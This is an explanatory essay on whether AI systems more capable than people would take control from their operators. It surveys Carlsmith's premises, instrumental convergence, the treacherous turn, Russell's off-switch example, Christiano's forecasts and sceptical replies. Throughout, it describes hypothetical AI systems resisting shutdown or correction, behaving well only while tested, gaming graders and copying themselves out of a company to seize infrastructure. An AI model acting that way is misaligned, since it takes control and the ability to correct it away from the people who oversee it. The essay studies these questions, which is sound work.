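# Would AI systems more capable than people take control from their operators?

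## The question and the steps between capability and control

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take control of human institutions from people against their will. Writers and mathematicians have discussed the possibility since the nineteenth century, though for most of that time nobody knew how to build such machines. AI systems now outperform people at a growing number of tasks, but people still own them, direct them and can switch them off. Researchers disagree far more about what would have to be true for superior ability to turn into control than about how great the ability is.

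### How far ahead the systems are, and who runs them

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, give the same tasks to the model, and work out the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In mathematics, AI systems have gone beyond what any person had managed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that in the same month Anthropic and then OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, released AI-written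 proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of algebraic computation that had been unproven since the late 1970s.

The lead is uneven, though. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the explanation is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy where a computer can check the answer and hard where success is vague or slow to show. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style projections with OpenAI's and Google's own data on AI use inside the two companies. At a stricter standard of 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long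 as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimated growth rate looks more reliable than the estimated length of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

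People hold all the formal power over AI systems. In law, an AI system is a product or a service, and it cannot own property, sign a contract in its own name or hold office. Its developer decides what to train it on and when to withdraw it, and the customer who runs it decides which accounts, files and networks it can reach. Developers use these powers routinely. For example, Alex Veiga of the Associated Press reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) that Anthropic has blocked people who tried to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance, and has tightened the limits on biological research in its latest models.

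Even the operators are less certain that their controls will keep working. Veiga also reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. (An agent here is a system that takes many steps in pursuit of a goal.) The 2026 International AI Safety Report was more guarded. It found early signs of some relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and it described the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous".

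### Capability, power and control

Much of the disagreement comes from people using words loosely. Capability is how well a system can perform a task or range of tasks, regardless of what it is allowed to do. Power is anything that helps many different agents pursue many different aims, such as money, authority, force or information. Control is the ability to decide what a system or institution does, and to reverse that decision later. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and has the authority to direct and stop it.

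A chess program on a laptop beats its owner every time, so it is far more capable than she is at chess. It has no power, because it has no money, no authority and nothing to trade. Its owner is also its operator, and she has control because she decides when it runs and can delete it. If she links the program to her bank account and lets it bet on its own games, it gains some power, although it still only plays chess, and no better than before. She keeps control as long as she can close the account. If she could no longer close it, perhaps because the bank accepted instructions only from the program, she would have lost control over that part of her life to the program.

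So power can grow while capability stands still, and capability can grow for decades without bringing any power. A similar gap separates power for AI systems from the loss of power by people. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that writers on takeover have mostly tried to show that AI systems might acquire vast power, and have paid much less attention to whether people would lose theirs as a result. He separates three things that people might lose:

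- Under domination, AI systems actively exercise illegitimate power over people and get them to do what they would not otherwise do.
- Under incapacitation, people lose the means to build decent lives, such as food, shelter and social ties.
- Under disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People might live comfortably and still have no say in where their society was going. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative.

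### Butler, Turing and Wiener

In the oldest version of the argument, machines take control but treat people well. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, sent a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The letter, signed "Cellarius", is at least half a joke. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that people were improving the way breeders improve livestock, and he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to look after people because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

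In Butler's letter, people become dependent on machines without the machines seizing control. He pointed to the growing number of people who spent their working lives tending machinery, and he expected people to keep improving machines out of self-interest, perhaps until machines could reproduce without help. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if readers found this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun. Although the letter is satirical, it implies a serious test, that people have lost control of a technology once they can no longer do without it.

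The British mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea nearly ninety years later in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He argued that if thinking machines were possible, they would soon surpass human abilities, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, the novel Butler had developed from his letter. These reasons all concern the machines' ability, and Turing gave no reason to think that ability leads to control. Most of the later literature is an attempt to supply or refute that step.

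In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, considered machines that pursue exactly the aim their makers wrote down. A machine that learned to win a war game might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. A fast enough machine could do its damage before anyone understood enough to step in. The damage would result from a badly stated goal and an operator who was too slow, even if the machine had no ambition.

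### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to lay out every step between capability and catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He considered systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what gaining and keeping power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith set out six premises about such systems for the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

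In the table, the running product is the probability that every premise so far is true. The last column repeats the calculation with the first two premises treated as certain. The labels come from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

| Premise | Content | Estimate | Running product | With the first two certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 100% |
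| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 26% |
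| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

The full sum is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent.

Progress in AI bears most directly on the first two premises, and by December 2026 it is hard to put either far below certainty. Companies already sell agents that plan and act over many steps, and AI systems already outdo the best people in parts of mathematics. Yet granting both premises in full raises the total only from about 5 per cent to about 10, because the other four still cut the probability by a factor of ten. The two premises that Carlsmith put at 40 per cent, on the difficulty of alignment and on full disempowerment, lower the total most. Setting those two to certainty and keeping his other figures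 gives 32 per cent. A reader who learns only that AI has become much more capable than anyone expected in 2021 therefore has good reason to worry somewhat more, but has learned little about the steps that are most in doubt.

Carlsmith's reasons for his middle figures explain that doubt. On alignment difficulty, he expected a fully safe system to be very hard to build, but was unsure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the conditions it meets. Ordinary testing should expose many faults, unless the system hides them. On power-seeking, he expected smaller incidents to give warning first, and expected companies to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he also noted that the world has many developers, that some of them are careless, and that the rest are under pressure to keep up. On disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times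 the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. A system seeking power would still have to get money, computing capacity and human help, while governments, companies and other AI systems worked against it.

The narrower question of who ends up in control doesn't need the last premise, that losing control would be a disaster. That premise is given a probability of 95 per cent, so leaving it out barely changes the result.

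### The objection to multiplying

These estimates come from one author, Carlsmith, who asked readers to hold them very lightly. He reported that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also admitted that the people he discussed the subject with most were already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his own total to more than 10 per cent.

Some critics object to estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of takeover, argued that this method lowers the estimate whatever the facts are, because a cautious person tends to give each step roughly even odds. Three such steps yield 12.5 per cent, and six yield about 1.5. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, noted that Carlsmith's 5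 per cent falls between the two. He cited the forecaster Nate Silver, who multiplied the probabilities of successive stages and greatly underestimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Whatever got Trump through the early stages would probably help him through the later ones too. The probabilities of later steps should therefore rise steeply once the earlier ones have happened, but people seldom raise them enough.

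Soares added that the choice of which outcome to split into steps biases the estimate. Survival can instead be split into three conditions that must all hold: enough time to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a competent research culture. At 50, 75 and 60 per cent, these give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. He offered the figures as an illustration, not as his own view.

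Carlsmith replied among the comments that some claims really do depend on several separate things. The chance that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and it would be a mistake to refuse to multiply the probabilities. He thought the steps of an argument should match real divisions in the facts, and that any common cause linking the steps should become a premise of its own. He saw no strong common cause linking how hard alignment is, how soon advanced AI arrives and how well society responds.

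He had also tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This agreement is weak support for the total, since he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions. The objection to the total is serious, and I would not rely on that figure for anything more precise than an order of magnitude.

The list of steps helps show where Soares and Carlsmith disagree. Soares gave the six premises probabilities of 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to about 69 per cent. If the first two premises, about how capable AI becomes and how much people want to build it, are treated as certain, Soares's figures give 81 per cent and Carlsmith's give 10. The remaining gap comes from their disagreement about alignment, power-seeking and disempowerment.

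### Three views and four disputes

Soares's figures reflect the view that sufficiently capable systems would take control. Defenders of this view rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Thorstad, who rejects the argument, observes that the usual defences of both the alignment and the power-seeking premises depend on instrumental convergence.

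Sceptics answer that control over institutions rests on property, law, force and the cooperation of other people, and that a system can be brilliant at its work without acquiring any of these.

Others expect people to give control away without a struggle. People might deliberately transfer decisions to AI systems (handover), or AI might gradually replace them in the economy, culture and the state (gradual disempowerment). Butler described a similar loss of control to machines. Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate excludes these cases because he counted only scenarios that centre on AI systems seeking power against their developers' intentions.

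The three views disagree on four points. The first is whether capable agents seek power whatever their goals, and the answer settles much of the power-seeking premise. The second is how AI systems have behaved so far, and how much their behaviour in tests reveals about what they would do elsewhere. The third is whether greater ability wins power against people who hold the money, the offices and the weapons, and the disempowerment premise depends largely on the answer. The fourth is whether people can oversee systems more capable than themselves. This matters to all three views because people who can still check and reverse a system's decisions have kept control, however much of the work they have passed to it.

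## The case that more capable systems would take control

Turing gave no reason why machines that surpass people should take control. Between 2007 and 2014, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed most of the explanation that researchers now debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, holds the most pessimistic version. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), which Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky helped write, sets out that version. Yudkowsky and Soares also published a book that year whose title states their conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments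 intervene soon and aggressively.

### Long tasks and unintended goals

A system that can run an engineering project for months is worth far more to customers than one that answers questions, but over months most plans go wrong somewhere. To finish anyway, the system has to notice obstacles, find ways around them and keep returning to the same outcome. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour and regards it as essentially the same thing as solving problems over a long period. The term describes what a system does and implies nothing about feelings. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, switches to another plan when its opponent spoils one, and it plays at full strength whoever the opponent is. If MIRI is right, developers cannot make a system able to finish long projects without also making it persistent.

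Developers also set a model's goal indirectly, through training. They give a neural network many tasks, score the results, and adjust the network's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Different goals can produce the same high-scoring behaviour. A model that aims to help its user and a model that aims for a good rating will both give answers that raters like, and will behave differently only where the rater is mistaken or absent. In public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings, warned that training rewards high scores rather than actual help, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

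MIRI compares training with natural selection, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce but did not make people want as many descendants as possible. It gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue to the end, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty, because a badly chosen goal is a danger only once developers know how to give a system the goal they choose.

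Today's chatbots are mostly helpful, which seems to be evidence against a takeover. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that they are helpful because they learned largely by imitating human writing, and it is easy to get helpful, honest behaviour from a good imitator. The essay predicts that later systems will depend on reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, and that such systems would treat people as one more mechanism to exploit. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), a review of a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Both sides accept that training will miss its target to some degree, but they disagree about how large a miss people could survive.

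### Intelligence and final goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it is his answer to the many people who first respond that a really intelligent system would notice that its goal was stupid or cruel and drop it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could have a great deal of that skill and use all of it to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

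Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future suffering but is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man might still be an excellent planner, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a system will do. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system could plan very well and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

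The orthogonality thesis has small exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom points out that some may be hard to build in practice, and the thesis gives no probability for any particular goal. It removes one reason to expect good goals, but the reason to expect bad ones has to come from the argument about training.

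### Survival, resources and freedom from correction

Omohundro argued that a harmless goal would not make a system harmless. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several tendencies that would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it would rate any action that lets someone unplug it very low and would resist being unplugged. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because both would allow more chess to be played.

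Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis and named five instrumental goals that would help in a wide range of situations: survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. For software, he considers keeping final goals more basic than survival. A program that exists in many copies loses little when one of them stops, but if its developers change the goal of every copy, none is left working towards the old one. Such a system therefore has reason to prevent its developers from correcting it.

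A system might seek a lot of resources even if its goal is small. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the system would continue as long as using the resources had no downside and it had no better use for them.

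Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, put the point this way: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) include the phrase and Russell's remedy, which is to make the robot unsure what its owner wants. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it waits for an owner who knows the plan's worth to either approve the plan or switch the robot off, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. A robot that is certain of its plan gains nothing from waiting, and if it thinks the owner might decide wrongly, it does better to disable the switch. The remedy works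 only if developers can give a system this uncertainty and make it last, and MIRI denies that present methods can instil any particular inner property.

The argument doesn't assume that AI systems would have a human lust for power. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" for this reason: most adults file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish takes pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates them. MIRI compares the danger to builders clearing weeds from a construction site because the weeds are in the way. On this argument, an AI without ambition, resentment or fear is no safer, provided that it pursues some outcome and people can get in its way.

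Butler supposed that machines would look after people because the machines would need them. Economists have a more careful version of that hope. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it, and notes that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

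Bostrom attached conditions to the thesis. An agent may not find more resources worth the effort if it lacks easy ways to gather and use them, or if it faces rivals of similar strength. He wrote that the effect of such rivals is not yet well understood. His argument is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious opposition, and it applies less clearly to the systems that would come before one. Mathematicians and philosophers still dispute whether the thesis can be proved for agents in general.

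### Good behaviour before the opportunity comes

A system with an unintended goal might also understand that its developers test models and retrain those that misbehave. Behaving well for now would protect its goal from retraining and probably lead to wider use. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits. If it ever expects more digits from destroying humanity, its conduct takes a "sinister turn" at once, with no change in its goal. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

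A trustworthy system and a patient, untrustworthy one would pass the same tests. MIRI compares testing to judging whether a candidate would abuse high office by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched. Developers can test a system only in situations where it could not take over, and these all differ from the situations where it could.

This part of the argument can be tested on weaker systems, even though it doesn't count good behaviour as evidence of good goals. It predicts that some models will try to hide their aims and fail before any model is good at it, and MIRI cites early experiments in which models did try and fail. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed over how well the decent behaviour of present systems predicts the behaviour of later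 ones that would far outnumber and outthink people. The answer depends on whether those later systems are trained similarly and face similar incentives to misbehave.

People who hold this view think we might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. When a bridge collapses, engineers can usually study the wreckage and change the design. But MIRI says AI developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", because a system that had taken control would have both the motive and the means to prevent anyone from retraining it. Even if people notice the problem in time, businesses may by then depend on AI so heavily that switching it off is very costly, and if one cautious developer stops, the others can carry on.

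### Speed, copies and AI research

The argument so far gives AI systems a motive for taking control. Proponents say the means would come from advantages that software has over people. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge a system by connecting more chips. MIRI adds that AI tends to pass through the human level quickly. In the board game Go, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within about a year.

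Copying may matter more than any of these. The computers used to train a model can then run many copies of it. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that copies no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them, perhaps hundreds of millions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the computers behind one advanced model could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

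At the low end of that range, there would be one million copies, each as able as a skilled employee but working ten times as fast and never stopping. In a 168-hour week, each copy would do 1,680 hours of human work, against 40 for the employee. The million copies would therefore do the work of 42 million employees, more than the number of people with jobs in Britain. A plan that would take one person a month, or 160 working hours, would take one copy 16 hours, so the copies could have it ready before the officials who are supposed to stop them had met.

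These figures assume that the work divides neatly among the copies and never has to wait for anything. But a project might take people 100 days, 90 for thinking and 10 for experiments that can't be sped up. At ten times human speed, the thinking would take 9 days and the whole project 19. At 10,000 times human speed, which MIRI treats as the minimum for superintelligence, the thinking would take 13 minutes, but the project would still take 10 days, only 9 fewer than at ten times human speed. MIRI concedes that tests would be a bottleneck, but replies that a fast thinker would plan so as to need fewer of them, as designers of space probes do. It would also prefer to work with very small machines or microbes, MIRI argues, because experiments on them run quickly. How much time this would save depends on physics and biology, and can't be determined from benchmarks of reasoning ability.

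Copies of one model would also find it easier to cooperate than people do. Human conspirators have to find allies they can trust, and they quarrel over the spoils. Copies start with the same goals, and Bostrom expected advanced software to be able to swap memories and download skills, so that every copy could immediately have what one had learned. Their shared goals would make them natural partners if they all sought a certain outcome in the world, but competitors if each sought a high score for itself.

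The last advantage is that AI can improve AI. Better systems do more of the research that produces the next systems, which do it better still. The mathematician I. J. Good called such a loop an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave people little time to react to each gain in ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel defends the prediction that this loop will bring superintelligence by 2030, although he has long argued that present models are less productive than they seem because they lack basic abilities to learn. In their debate, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

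### Christiano's forecast

Christiano's warning in Toronto attracted attention partly because of his career. He once led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening lecture, in which he said that he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and that if development continued as fast as possible the odds would be "something like a coin flip". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, as people are today, and that even a president would have no more hope of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military.

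A few days later, speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave figures for the coming year. He thought the risk of takeover was nearer 10 per cent than 1, and significantly above 10 if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within the year at about one in three, again if nobody slowed down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his full-speed figures imply that the chance of takeover would be more than three in ten once superintelligence existed. Carlsmith's 2021 figures gave a chance of about one in ten if the first two premises were certain, though for systems that need not be superintelligent.

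He expects such short timescales because of the automation of AI research. In passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expects automation to raise both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into building the next systems. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario that worries him, in which a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government.

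Christiano also explained why slowing down might fail. The leading developers' security is weak, so if one of them built a dangerous system and held it back, somebody might steal it or the methods behind it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to stop work on better algorithms now, until they can protect what they already have.

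These are the judgements of one very well-informed person, and they are not based on a calculation that others could check. Events will not quickly show whether he is right, because a year without a takeover is the likely outcome even if the risk is 10 per cent. The forecast does show that someone who has worked on alignment for years considers every step of the argument a real possibility, and that the speed of AI research has made an old theoretical worry immediate for him.

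### When an attempt would be worth making

Most versions of the argument move quickly from "power would be useful" to "the system would try to seize it". Carlsmith later came to think that his own 2021 report had done this to some extent, and he set out a framework that separates the two claims. In it, a system must meet three kinds of condition before it would rationally attempt a takeover. First, it must be able to make and carry out plans that include takeover. Second, it must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for it to benefit from a takeover. A system that has to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. Third, its incentives, taken together, must favour the attempt.

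A system's incentive to take control depends on five things: the chance of success, how much the system values the world it would then control, how much it dislikes the means (lying or killing, for instance), how bad a failed attempt would be, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. In a simple model, the system attempts a takeover if the expected value of trying exceeds the value of that alternative. The figures in the table are invented, and success is worth 100 before subtracting any dislike of the means.

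| System | Behaving well | Failed attempt | Dislike of the means | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| More content with its situation | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| More averse to failure | 50 | −100 | 0 | 75% |
| Stronger scruples | 50 | 0 | 40 | 83% |
| All three changes | 90 | −100 | 40 | No chance is enough |

Greater capability raises the chance of success, which is only one of the five quantities. Training and the way developers treat a system might change the others. Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument depends heavily on a seldom-stated assumption, that the system could take over very easily and by many routes. If success is almost certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter, and every system in the table except the last would make the attempt. If there are also many routes, the system can look for one that its scruples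 don't forbid. He agrees that a system in that position would be extremely dangerous.

If a system has a moderate chance of taking control and few ways to do it, whether it tries depends on the details of its motives, and fairly crude training against deception or violence might be enough to prevent an attempt. Carlsmith thinks these intermediate systems are very important, because people might use their work to make later ones safe. MIRI has little faith in that plan and considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align AI.

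### What evidence of capability cannot supply

Longer time horizons and new mathematical proofs are evidence about whether and how soon superhuman systems will exist, and how many skilled people a data centre might replace. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts examined the rest of the argument and identified where it needs more support.

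One open question is what kind of goals useful systems have. A system can work steadily towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace imagines AI that makes plans and forecasts for Walmart, the American retailer, and behaves like someone trying to make the company profitable, but never considers manipulating everybody's brain to do so. Such a system could succeed at long tasks, and so could one that takes every opportunity. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see what a system does when it could reach its goal by effective but unwelcome means.

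It is also unclear how far the goals that training produces differ from the intended ones, and how much difference would be too much. People's values also differ, and they mostly live with that. Grace observes that AI systems learn some complicated things, such as what a human face looks like, very accurately, and that if they learned values equally well, the remaining error might be harmless. Behaviour in tests cannot fully settle this if a system can tell when it is being tested, so the evidence would have to come from inside the model or from situations it does not recognise as tests.

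Finally, the argument needs evidence that superhuman systems could succeed in taking control. An estimate that the copies could do as much thinking as 42 million workers does not account for who owns the data centre, who would carry out the copies' orders, or what other AI systems would be doing in the meantime.

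## The case that capability is not power

Sceptics about an AI takeover start from facts such as that every data centre has an owner and depends on other people to supply its electricity, repair it and act on its output. They have six main reasons to doubt that superior ability would bring control, and each could be wrong without undermining the others. Some of these reasons become much weaker as AI systems act more independently, while others barely change.

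### Authority and trust

AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) points out that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Physicists, for example, do not run the world. Under this second definition, the claim that intelligence brings power needs evidence, whereas the first makes it true by definition.

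Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy create a false picture of power because their designers made them to reward little besides strategic reasoning. Developers make AI systems smarter by training them on coding and other work that customers pay for, and he sees only a weak connection between that training and power. He accepts that an AI system could also have a politician's skills and drives.

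These examples show that intelligence is not enough for power, but they don't show that it hardly helps. Ambition, charm and luck could decide who reaches the top even if intelligence improved everyone's chances. People may also be too alike for comparisons between them to reveal what a far greater intelligence could do. Grace doubts that, because the human range is wide, at least in chess. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, about 2,000 points separate the best human players from the worst, while amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than random moves.

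A better reply is that people can give authority to a system that has none of its own. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) discusses the use of an algorithm to award public contracts in Albania, where corruption in procurement is a recognised problem. Matching bids to requirements looks like a technical task, so the benefits of automating it seem large and the drawbacks small. But the article warns that procurement can be political too, and that a governing coalition might make such a system hard to remove. The algorithm needs no charm or following, because its legitimacy comes from the government that installs it. Patel's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that AI systems would seize power than against the claim that people would give it to them.

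Patel himself expects AI to win, but through automated firms that outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". Intelligence does much more for groups than for the individuals in them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but a Britain with many people like him built a global empire. Suppose automated firms start with 1 per cent of a country's output and grow by 50 per cent a year, while all other firms grow by 2 per cent. The automated firms would produce more than half of the output after 12 years, without deceiving anyone or breaking a law. If people still owned them, no takeover would have happened, but the owners would depend on businesses they could not run themselves.

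One reader replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum that copies of an AI would not have Trevithick's problem. Human groups have to combine people with different abilities, and power goes to whoever is best at directing the others. Thousands of near-identical copies could each understand technology as well as a physicist and people as well as a politician. They would still need outsiders to obey them, sell to them or leave them alone, so being copies would remove only part of their need for trust.

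### Institutions and accumulated knowledge

Grace also argues that people get most of their power from the society they live in. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because he inherits the discoveries of millions of people and has banks, roads and communications that let strangers work together. An AI system as clever as one person would similarly get most of its power from its place in society, including whether people employ it, pay it and listen to it.

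We should therefore not expect a single AI somewhat smarter than any person to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of a mathematician as gifted as John von Neumann. Grace allows for exceptions in fields, such as mathematics in 2026, where progress depends on the hardest problem that anyone can solve. In those fields, an AI slightly better than the best person would surpass all of humanity. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from the shared stock of knowledge. Her argument is much weaker when applied to millions of copies of an AI working together than to a single AI.

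The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that even a great many capable systems could replace an institution. They build on Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who also studied administration. Simon argued that people usually have to settle for good-enough solutions because they can't find the best ones. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026) adds the idea of a coarse-graining, a simplified representation that keeps some features of a complicated thing and discards the rest. Markets and bureaucracies use coarse-grainings to coordinate millions of strangers. A large language model is another, a summary of an enormous body of training text.

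Any summary leaves something out, and the choice of what to leave out helps some people and harms others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Elevator owners could then mix good wheat with worse until the mixture just qualified for a more valuable grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how a system that looked purely technical was hurting them. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar fights over AI, but think people may find it even harder to describe what has been left out.

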